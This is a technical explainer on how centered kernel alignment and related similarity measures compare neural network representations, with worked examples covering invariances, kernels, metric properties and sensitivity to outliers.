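# How reliably CKA and other embedding similarity measures reveal the internal representations of neural networks

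## Activations, embeddings and similarity scores

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes a new list to the next layer, until the last layer gives the network's answer. People can check the answer, but the individual numbers in the lists between layers seldom have a meaning anyone could name. Researchers therefore often run the same inputs through two networks, record the lists, and compute a single score for how similar they are. The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks. Researchers usually take a high value as evidence that two networks represent their inputs in much the same way. The strength of that evidence depends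 partly on which lists they compare.

### One input, layer by layer

The example network here is small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers as input, has a first hidden layer of three units and a second of two, and outputs one number. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. Each one computes *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of numbers entering the layer, *W* holds the weights, *b* holds fixed offsets (all zero here) and σ is a simple function applied to every number. A common choice for σ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

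Let the three units of the first hidden layer compute *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁. The input (1, 2) gives 3, −1 and 1, which ReLU turns into (3, 0, 1). Those three numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form its activation vector for this input. In the second hidden layer, one unit subtracts the third activation from the first, and the other adds the second and the third, which gives (2, 1). The output is the difference between these two, 1. Two further inputs pass through in the same way:

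| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 2) | (3, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| B = (2, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| C = (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |

A layer's representation is the matrix of vectors it produces for a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Here the first hidden layer's representation has three rows and three columns, and the second's has three rows and two columns. A representation depends on the inputs as much as on the network, so a similarity score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Two networks' representations may be very similar for holiday photographs and barely similar for X-ray images.

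Researchers can also study what a single network's representation contains, usually with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. In the example, a probe on the second hidden layer needs only the first column to separate A and B (2 and 3) from C (0). Probing has a known weakness, which is that a probe can find information the network never uses. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), a study of a model that controls robots, describes probing as potentially correlational for this reason. The study therefore trains the same probes on the raw embeddings that enter the network, as a baseline.

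### How a text becomes one vector

Language models split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate vector for each token at every layer. A sentence of ten tokens therefore has ten vectors at each layer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) writes the vector of token *n* at layer *l* as **x** with both indices attached. A representation needs one row per input, so researchers have to choose how to reduce a text's token vectors to one.

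Pooling combines the vectors of a text's tokens into a single vector. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes it as a weighted sum, α₁**x**₁ + … + αₙ**x**ₙ. Last-token pooling gives the final token a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Mean pooling gives every token the weight 1/*n*. For a three-token text with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 1), last-token pooling returns (4, 1) and mean pooling returns (2, 1).

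In a model that generates text, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Yet *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training prepares this vector to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence. Mean pooling weights all tokens equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. That study also tried max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each column and is more sensitive to outliers. Last-token pooling did best on one of its three tasks and max pooling on the other two. Older BERT-type models, in which every token can draw on every other, often use the first token instead.

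The choice of pooling method can determine whether a comparison detects similarity. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the matching pictures. They found measurable similarity when they averaged over the tokens at each layer, but no strong signal when they used only the last token.

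A model's output embedding is the final vector it returns for an input. It usually comes from the last layer, after pooling, and is often the only vector that a user of a closed model can obtain. Developers of text-embedding models commonly train them further on pairs of texts so that, for example, a question's embedding is close to its answer's and far from those of unrelated passages. Like any other representation, a set of output embeddings is a table with one row per input, but it covers only one of the model's many layers.

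### Why researchers compare relations among inputs

Comparing two representations of the same inputs column by column fails because the order of the units is arbitrary. If the first and third units in the first hidden layer of the small network are swapped, along with the weights that read from them, input A gives (1, 0, 3) instead of (3, 0, 1), but every later number, including the output, stays the same. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) states the general rule that any reordering of a hidden layer's neurons, with the weights rearranged to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. There is no reason to expect two networks that start training from different random weights to end up with their units in the same order.

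Two representations often have different numbers of columns. The open text-embedding models that Zhang and colleagues list return vectors of 312 to 4,096 numbers. One family of measures tries to handle this mismatch by searching for the rotation, or the matching of units, that brings one representation closest to the other. Kornblith and colleagues instead borrowed a method from neuroscience. They measured how similar every pair of inputs is within each representation, then compared the two sets of pairwise similarities.

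The table of those similarities is the Gram matrix. Its entry for two inputs is the inner product of their activation vectors: multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results. For A and B in the first hidden layer this is 3 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9. The full table for that layer is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| **B** | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

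For the second hidden layer it is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both tables have three rows and three columns, although one layer has three units and the other two, because the size of a Gram matrix depends only on the number of inputs. The order of the units doesn't affect the matrix. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write it as a sum with one term for each unit, and a sum is the same in any order. The exchange of units described above turns A and B into (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their inner product is still 9.

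The two tables also resemble each other, because in both layers A and B have a larger inner product with each other than either has with C. CKA measures this resemblance by centring each table, treating it as one long vector, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

A Gram matrix does not record which units responded to which inputs, and its inner products depend on both the direction and the length of the activation vectors. In the second hidden layer, A has a larger inner product with B (7) than with itself (5) because B's vector is longer. Other measures use other relations, such as the distances between inputs or the identity of each input's nearest neighbours.

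### Similar inside, similar in behaviour

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), the standard survey of the field, sorts more than thirty representational measures into six families. It distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the activations that two networks produce for the same inputs at some pair of layers, from functional similarity, which concerns only their outputs. The survey defines functional similarity for classifiers, whose outputs are scores for named classes.

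Hidden-layer activations and classifier outputs need different similarity measures, because the columns of a classifier's output have fixed meanings. If the third column is "cat" in one network, it is "cat" in the other, so the columns don't need to be aligned. A measure that ignores column order would rate a network that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat as equivalent to one that labels them all correctly. For hidden layers, however, a measure should ignore column order, because the order of the units is arbitrary.

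An output embedding is something the model returns, but its columns have no agreed meaning, so comparing two sets of embeddings is a representational comparison at the last layer. To compare function as well, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) fits a linear probe on one model's embeddings, freezes it and applies it to another model's. If the probe still works, the same linear boundary works for both models. The test makes most sense for a model and its fine-tuned descendant, because there is reason to expect their columns to correspond.

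Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. However, two networks can behave alike and still work differently inside. They may agree only because the inputs are so easy that any competent network would get them right, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. A high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar behaviour either, because the measure may ignore the differences that affect behaviour.

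Two models whose output embeddings agree do not necessarily have similar hidden layers. Theiss and colleagues exhibit networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) finds that even for models with nearly the same output probabilities, whether their representations are similar depends on how one measures closeness. People still commonly infer similar hidden layers from similar output embeddings because the embedding is the easiest vector to get. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, observe that studies which use representations to assess models typically rely on one per model, most often the final embedding.

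The other inference, that a high score means two representations are the same, would be open to question even if researchers had recorded every layer. A score reduces the agreements and disagreements among all pairs of inputs (499,500 pairs for a thousand inputs) to one number, so many different patterns of disagreement can produce the same value. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list this among the field's open problems in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. They write that it is often unclear whether a given score reflects strong similarity with small discrepancies or weak similarity with large differences that nobody yet understands.

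### What the scores are for

Similarity scores are nonetheless now routinely used. Kornblith and colleagues asked whether networks of the same design learn similar representations from different random starting weights, and whether the layers of one architecture correspond to those of another. Lu and colleagues cite a later study, from 2021, that used CKA to compare convolutional networks, the older standard for images, with vision transformers. It found that the two differ in early layers and become more similar in later ones.

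Other studies track one network over time. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA to examine how hidden layers change when a network learns a new task and loses an old one. Researchers have made similar comparisons of language models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. More recently, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averaged CKA over all pairs of layers in two language models and related the result to how the models behave when they interact.

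The idea of comparing tables of pairwise similarities comes from neuroscience. In brain data, the rows still stand for stimuli, but the columns are brain recordings instead of a network's units. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) sets out a common framework for both cases. The results that Lu and colleagues collect include a 2024 finding that the more closely models agree with one another, the better they match brain data.

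The most ambitious claim based on similarity scores is that models move towards one shared representation of the world as they grow, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues argued this in 2024. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, and better language models resembled vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues reported these results with a nearest-neighbour measure because CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

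Two papers have since narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance similarity. Most of the trend in CKA and other measures that use all pairs of inputs then disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. They reported that larger models increasingly share the links that connect the whole set of inputs, but agree much less on the distances along those links.

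## How centered kernel alignment is calculated

Linear CKA, the most widely used version, compares Gram matrices of plain inner products. It takes two representations of the same *n* inputs, *X* with *p*₁ columns and *Y* with *p*₂, and is calculated in four steps.

1. Centre every column of *X* and *Y* by subtracting its mean, so that each unit averages zero over the inputs.
2. Form the Gram matrices *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, where the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.
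3. Multiply *K* and *L* entry by entry and add up the products. The total is their inner product, ⟨*K*, *L*⟩.
4. Divide by ‖*K*‖ × ‖*L*‖. The Frobenius norm ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of *K*'s squared entries, which is the length of *K* read as one long vector.

Suppose four inputs A, B, C and D produce the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in a layer of two units, so that they sit at the corners of a square. Both columns already average zero. In a second representation the first unit responds three times as strongly, which gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The two Gram matrices, with *K* on the left and *L* on the right, are:

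| *K* | A | B | C | D | | *L* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | | **A** | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | | **B** | 8 | 10 | −10 | −8 |
| **C** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | | **C** | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| **D** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | | **D** | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the sixteen products equal 20 and the rest are zero, so ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ = 160. The norms are √32 ≈ 5.66 and √1312 ≈ 36.22, so CKA is 160 / (5.66 × 36.22) = 0.78. If the first unit responds ten times as strongly, CKA falls to 0.71. For a stretch by any factor *s*, the score is (*s*² + 1) / √(2(*s*⁴ + 1)), which never drops below 0.707. At that limit the square has become a line and the second unit no longer matters. Losing that unit, which held half the layer's original variance, therefore lowers CKA by only 0.29.

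Centring has a large effect. Adding 10 to the first unit's activation for every input moves the square sideways without changing its shape. The cosine between the old and new Gram matrices is 1 with centring but 0.014 without it, because the constant 10 dominates every inner product in the new matrix.

### Two formulas for one number

Kornblith and colleagues write CKA in terms of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

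HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and *H* is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/*n*. Multiplying a matrix by *H* on one side subtracts the column means, and on the other side the row means. The formula therefore accepts uncentred Gram matrices and centres them itself. Researchers more often compute linear CKA from the centred activations directly:

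CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Centring twice is the same as centring once (*HH* = *H*), and the factors inside a trace can move from the end to the front, so tr(*KHLH*) = tr(*HKH* × *HLH*). For a linear kernel, *HKH* is *XX*ᵀ with the columns of *X* centred, and *HLH* is *YY*ᵀ with the columns of *Y* centred. The numerator is then tr(*XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ), which is the entry-by-entry sum ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ from step 3. Moving the last *Y*ᵀ to the front gives tr(*Y*ᵀ*XX*ᵀ*Y*), the sum of the squared entries of *Y*ᵀ*X*. The same steps turn HSIC(*K*, *K*) into ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² and HSIC(*L*, *L*) into ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖², and the factors of (*n* − 1)² cancel, so the two agree. In the example, *Y*ᵀ*X* has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of its squared entries is 144 + 16 = 160, as before.

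The HSIC form compares inputs with inputs, and the other form compares units with units. In the unit form, the numerator is a sum of squares, so CKA cannot be negative. When each layer has a single unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25. The choice between the forms mainly affects memory and computation. For 10,000 inputs and layers of 1,000 units, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while *Y*ᵀ*X* has one million.

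In the small network from the previous section, the second unit of the second hidden layer gave 1 for all three inputs, so centring turns its column into zeros. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.96, but three inputs are far too few to draw conclusions from this value, because small samples bias CKA upwards.

### Changes that leave the score alone

CKA is invariant to rotating or reflecting all activation vectors, because this preserves every inner product between them. If the square turns by 45 degrees, its corners move to (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0) and so on, but *K* stays the same, so CKA between the original and rotated squares is 1. Reordering the units is a special case of such a transformation. CKA is also invariant to multiplying all activations by the same number, which scales the numerator and denominator equally, and to adding a constant to a unit's activations, which centring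 removes.

Stretching one unit does change CKA, as the fall to 0.78 showed. This may seem like a defect, because the next layer can easily compensate for the stretch. If the first unit's activations triple and the next layer divides its weights for that unit by three, the network's output stays the same. More generally, the next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the activations, meaning any mixing and rescaling of the units that loses no information. Klabunde and colleagues trace the argument that similarity measures should ignore all such maps to the 2017 paper that proposed SVCCA, one of the measures described below.

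A similarity measure that is unaffected by rotations, reflections and the rescaling of single units is also unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that is unaffected by rotations and reflections but not by the rescaling of single units, and supported the choice with a theorem.

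Take any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, and any two representations *X* and *Y* of *n* inputs by *p* units, where *p* is at least *n* and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. The measure must then give *X* and *Y* the same score against every third representation. The proof finds a map that turns one into the other:

1. Add *p* − *n* rows to *X*, chosen at right angles to its existing rows, so that it becomes a square invertible matrix *X*′.
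2. Do the same to *Y* to obtain *Y*′.
3. Set *A* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′. This matrix is invertible, and *X*′*A* = *Y*′.
4. Read off the first *n* rows of that equation, which say that *XA* = *Y*.

Since the measure is unaffected by *A*, it does not distinguish *X* from *Y*. With 1,000 inputs and a layer of 4,096 units, it would give a trained network and a randomly initialised one the same score, provided that both matrices have full rank. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has examples.

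The theorem does not apply when there are many more inputs than units, as there can be when a study treats every token of a large text collection as an input. For that case, Kornblith and colleagues argue instead that training depends on scale. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching an axis changes what the next layer learns and when. They also observed that networks trained from different random starts share their large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to two networks that match only in those directions and to two that match only in the smallest ones.

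Because linear CKA is not invariant to all invertible linear transformations, two layers can hold the same linearly readable information, so that an unregularised linear probe does equally well on both, and still score well below 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) analyses this for aligned representations and shows that linear CKA still depends on how strongly each feature is weighted. Scaling or duplicating a feature changes the weight of its contribution to the Gram matrix, and a redundant extra feature can add a new direction. In the square example, copying the first unit and halving the next layer's weights that read it lowers CKA from 1 to 0.95. A low CKA therefore does not show that two layers contain different information, because the score measures the geometry of the inputs, including the relative size of its directions.

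### Older measures and close relatives

Linear CKA predates 2019. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) traces the alignment of Gram matrices to Cristianini and colleagues and the centred version to a 2012 paper by Cortes and colleagues. It defines linear CKA as identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since the 1970s to extend the squared correlation from pairs of variables to pairs of tables. The usual formula for the RV coefficient replaces *X*ᵀ*X*, *Y*ᵀ*Y* and *Y*ᵀ*X* with covariance matrices, which differ from them only by a factor that cancels.

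Other measures differ from CKA in what they compare or what they ignore. The table gives each measure's formula or procedure and its score when one axis of the square is stretched.

| Measure | Formula or procedure | Stretch by 3 | Stretch by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, RV coefficient | ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| RSA | Rank correlation between two lists of pairwise distances | 0.87 | 0.87 |
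| CCA | Average of the canonical correlations | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | Keep the directions that hold 99% of the variance, then apply CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗ / (‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖) | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscience method that inspired CKA. A researcher computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each representation, lists the values above the diagonal of each table, and correlates the two lists. The dissimilarity can be Euclidean distance, as in the table above, or one minus a correlation. RSA commonly uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It gives 0.87 for both stretches because the six distances have the same order whether the factor is 3 or 10.

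RSA and CKA can be equivalent with suitable centring, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) applies its results on CKA directly to centred RSA. In ordinary use, the two tend to agree but are not interchangeable. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) computed both on brain recordings made while people looked at scenes, and the scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. However, CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a later visual area, and lower alignment in early visual areas. The study attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

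Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns of *X* and the weighted sum of the columns of *Y* that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower representation runs out of dimensions. The similarity score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. Invertible linear maps don't change the score, so a representation and a stretched copy of it score 1. Centring uses up one dimension, so with four inputs, as the theorem predicts, any two layers with three or more units get a perfect score if their centred columns span all three remaining dimensions.

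Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) is meant to remove noise by first reducing each representation to the principal components that together explain a fixed share of its variance, usually 99 per cent. When the square is stretched by 10, the first axis holds 99.01 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA discards the second unit and still returns 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show how CCA and CKA are related by writing both in terms of principal components. Let *u*ᵢ be the pattern over the inputs that belongs to the *i*-th component of *X*, and λᵢ the matching eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Let *v*ⱼ and μⱼ be the same for *Y*. Then:

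Mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / *p*₁

Linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between the patterns of the two representations. CCA gives every overlap the same weight, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two patterns. Stretching the square by 3 in one direction changes its eigenvalues from 4 and 4 to 36 and 4 but leaves its patterns unchanged, so CKA is the cosine between the lists (4, 4) and (36, 4).

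Replacing every eigenvalue λ with λ / (λ + κ) gives a range of scores between these extremes. Setting κ to zero makes all weights equal and gives the CCA result, while a very large κ gives linear CKA. In the example, the score is 1 at κ = 0, 0.96 at κ = 4, and approaches 0.78 as κ grows. Which linear maps to ignore is therefore a matter of degree. Kornblith and colleagues advised against using the intermediate scores for exploration, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the outcome would depend on the sample size.

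Procrustes distance is one of the alignment measures mentioned earlier. It is the distance that remains between *X* and *Y* after the best rotation or reflection *Q*:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗)

The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in each of its main directions. Rotating the square can't bring it closer to its copy stretched by 3. Each corner is 2 away from its counterpart, so the distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4. Dividing ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗ by the two norms gives the similarity version in the table.

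Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity both use the singular values of the matrix *X*ᵀ*Y*, but CKA sums their squares, while Procrustes sums the values themselves. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest shared directions. Procrustes distance is defined by aligning two representations, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that it can also be computed from their Gram matrices alone, as CKA can. In this form it is the Bures distance from quantum information theory.

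They also found that the Procrustes similarity and CKA could differ by a factor of two or three on randomly generated matrices. Their bounds on one measure given the other depend on the ranks of the Gram matrices, which are the numbers of dimensions that the centred representations occupy. If both ranks are 100, a CKA of 0.1 is compatible with any Procrustes similarity from 0.03 to 1, so a useful threshold for one measure does not carry over to the other.

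### RBF CKA and its bandwidth

The HSIC formula works with any valid kernel, that is, any function that gives the similarity of two inputs and behaves like an inner product. The most common alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

*k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With a small σ only close neighbours count as similar, while with a large σ long distances matter too. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between activation vectors, separately for each representation. Without this step RBF CKA would depend on the scale of the activations, because doubling them all would double the distances but leave σ unchanged.

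In the square example the median distance is 2, and after stretching by 3 it is 6. With σ equal to each representation's median distance, RBF CKA between the two is 0.78, almost the same as linear CKA. With σ at a fifth of the median, it rises to 0.97, because the corners of the original square then have almost no similarity to one another and those of the stretched one have little. Both kernel matrices approach the identity matrix, in which each input is similar only to itself. As σ shrinks to zero, this happens to any two representations whose inputs all have distinct activations, and the score approaches 1 whatever the networks have learned. A high RBF CKA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bandwidth.

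As σ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA, as Alvarez (2026) explains in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The RBF kernel is exp(−*u*), where *u* is the squared distance between two examples divided by 2σ². When σ is large, *u* is close to zero, so the kernel is roughly 1 − *u*. Centring removes the 1 and turns the table of −½ × squared distance into exactly the centred table of inner products. Normalisation then cancels the remaining factor of 1/σ².

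How large σ has to be depends on the data. If σ is expressed as a multiple of the median distance, the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. In the square, ρ is only 1.41, so a σ of one median distance already gave nearly the linear result. One very distant input raises ρ, and σ then has to be larger to get close to the linear result.

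Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear one by default. However, agreement between the two only weakly confirms a result if the RBF bandwidth is so wide that both versions give nearly the same number.

### Why CKA is not a distance

The dissimilarity 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Researchers who compare many networks often use 1 − CKA to cluster the networks or draw a map of them, and such methods usually assume that the inequality holds. For example, take the original square, a copy with its first axis stretched by 3 and another copy with its second axis stretched by 3. The square is at a dissimilarity of 0.22 from each copy, but the copies are at 0.78 from each other, which is more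 than 0.22 + 0.22 = 0.44.

Harvey and colleagues give an identity that explains the failure:

1 − CKA = ½ ‖*K*/‖*K*‖ − *L*/‖*L*‖‖²

The right-hand side is half of a squared distance, and squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 for each short step but 4 for the whole way. Taking the square root would fix this. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the angle whose cosine is CKA. In the example the angles are 38.7, 38.7 and 77.3 degrees, so the inequality holds, and the two smaller angles add up to the largest apart from rounding.

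Their wider proposal, the family of shape metrics, builds the triangle inequality into the measure. One first chooses a set of transformations to ignore, such as all reorderings of the units or all rotations and reflections. The distance between two representations is what remains after the best transformation from this set. Two conditions guarantee a proper distance:

- The set must form a group, so that it contains the reverse of each transformation and the combination of any two. This makes the distance the same in both directions.
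- No transformation may change the distance between two representations when it acts on both.

The triangle inequality then follows from combining two alignments. Aligning *Y* with *Z* and then applying the alignment of *Z* with *X* is a permitted way to align *Y* with *X*, though perhaps not the best one. The best alignment leaves a distance no larger than this one does, so the direct distance between *X* and *Y* is at most the sum of the other two. Procrustes distance is the member of the family that ignores rotations and reflections. CCA also belongs to the family if the variance is first equalised in all directions and the average correlation is converted to an angle.

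Williams and colleagues found violations of the triangle inequality in real data, although they counted them for measures other than CKA. Among 1,128 pairs of mouse brain areas, a dissimilarity based on regularised canonical correlations broke the inequality for 17 pairs, and RSA with rank correlation broke it for 14. Among 100,000 pairs of image-classification networks, compared at their first layer, the canonical-correlation measure broke it for 10,128. Hierarchical clustering of the brain areas also produced a different tree when they converted the same correlations to angles.

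Converting CKA to an angle doesn't change which of two networks is closer to a third, because the angle always rises as CKA falls. The conversion matters when an analysis adds, averages or maps the dissimilarities. A two-dimensional map can mislead even when it is based on proper distances. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce the distances among their networks with little distortion, but a two-dimensional plot distorted them badly.

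## Outliers, shifted groups and high-variance directions

Linear CKA gives most weight to the inputs with the longest activation vectors and to the directions with the most variance. If one input's vector becomes ten times as long, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix grows a hundredfold. The Frobenius norm squares that entry, so its contribution to the sum grows ten thousandfold. A few inputs or directions can therefore determine the score. CKA can be low for two representations that work equally well in a network, or high for two that differ in something the network relies on.

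### Moving some of the inputs far away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to linear CKA when part of the data moves. Start with a centred representation *X* of *n* inputs. Leave a group *S* where it is, and move every other input by the same distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows without limit, CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

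ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖*m*‖² / *V* × √PR

- ρ is the share of the inputs that belong to *S*.
- *m* is the average activation vector of *S*, so ‖*m*‖² is the squared distance from the centre of that group to the centre of all the inputs.
- *V* is the average squared length of the activation vectors, which equals the total variance of *X*.
- PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of *X*. It estimates how many dimensions *X* effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one line, and 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 dimensions.

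The part of the formula before √PR is the share of the variance of *X* that lies between the two groups rather than within them. The direction of the move does not appear in the formula. It also makes no difference which group moves, because after centring, shifting one group to the right is the same as shifting the other to the left.

A short derivation shows where the formula comes from:

1. Let *u* be a list with one number per input: ρ for each input that moves and −(1 − ρ) for each input that stays. After centring, the altered representation is *Y* = *X* + *c* *uv*ᵀ, where *v* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the move.
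2. For large *c* the second term dominates, so the Gram matrix of *Y* approaches *c*²*uu*ᵀ. The entries of this table are positive for two inputs from the same group and negative for two inputs from different groups.
3. The cosine between that table and *K* = *XX*ᵀ is *u*ᵀ*Ku* / (‖*u*‖² ‖*K*‖). Here *u*ᵀ*Ku* = *n*²ρ²‖*m*‖², ‖*u*‖² = *n*ρ(1 − ρ) and ‖*K*‖ = *nV* / √PR, which together give the formula.

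In the limit, the altered Gram matrix depends only on which points moved, and CKA measures how well the split between moved and unmoved points matches the original geometry.

The square from the previous section, with corners A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (−1, −1), shows how much the limit depends on which group moves. Suppose C and D move while A and B stay. The centre of A and B is (1, 0), so ‖*m*‖² = 1. The average squared length is 2, PR = 2 because the two eigenvalues are equal, and ρ / (1 − ρ) = 1. The limit is therefore ½ × √2 = 0.71. Moving C and D to the left by 4 has the same effect as stretching the first axis by a factor of 3, so CKA is 0.78, as before.

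Now the opposite corners B and C move while A and D stay. The centre of A and D is the centre of the whole square, so ‖*m*‖² = 0 and the limit is 0. CKA falls to 0.28 after a move of 4 and to 0.05 after a move of 10. Both cases move two inputs by the same distance, but the scores differ because the original square already separated left from right and did not separate the two diagonal pairs.

A single outlier is the extreme case. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, and one input of typical length moves. That input originally accounted for about one ten-thousandth of the variance, so the limit is 0.0001 × √100 = 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. The limit does not show how far the input has to move. In this example, it takes about 32 times the typical length of an activation vector to bring CKA down to roughly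 0.7, and about 100 times to bring it down to 0.1.

The limit is small for a lone outlier because one input is a tiny share of the data. Davari and colleagues argue that the limit will usually be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. The weight decay argument fails because shrinking all activations reduces ‖*m*‖² and *V* by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

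### The tests on cubes and photographs

In the first experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They drew another 10,000 from an identical cube whose centre lay 1.1 away along the first axis, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances between points within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA with the original arrangement soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the distance grows.

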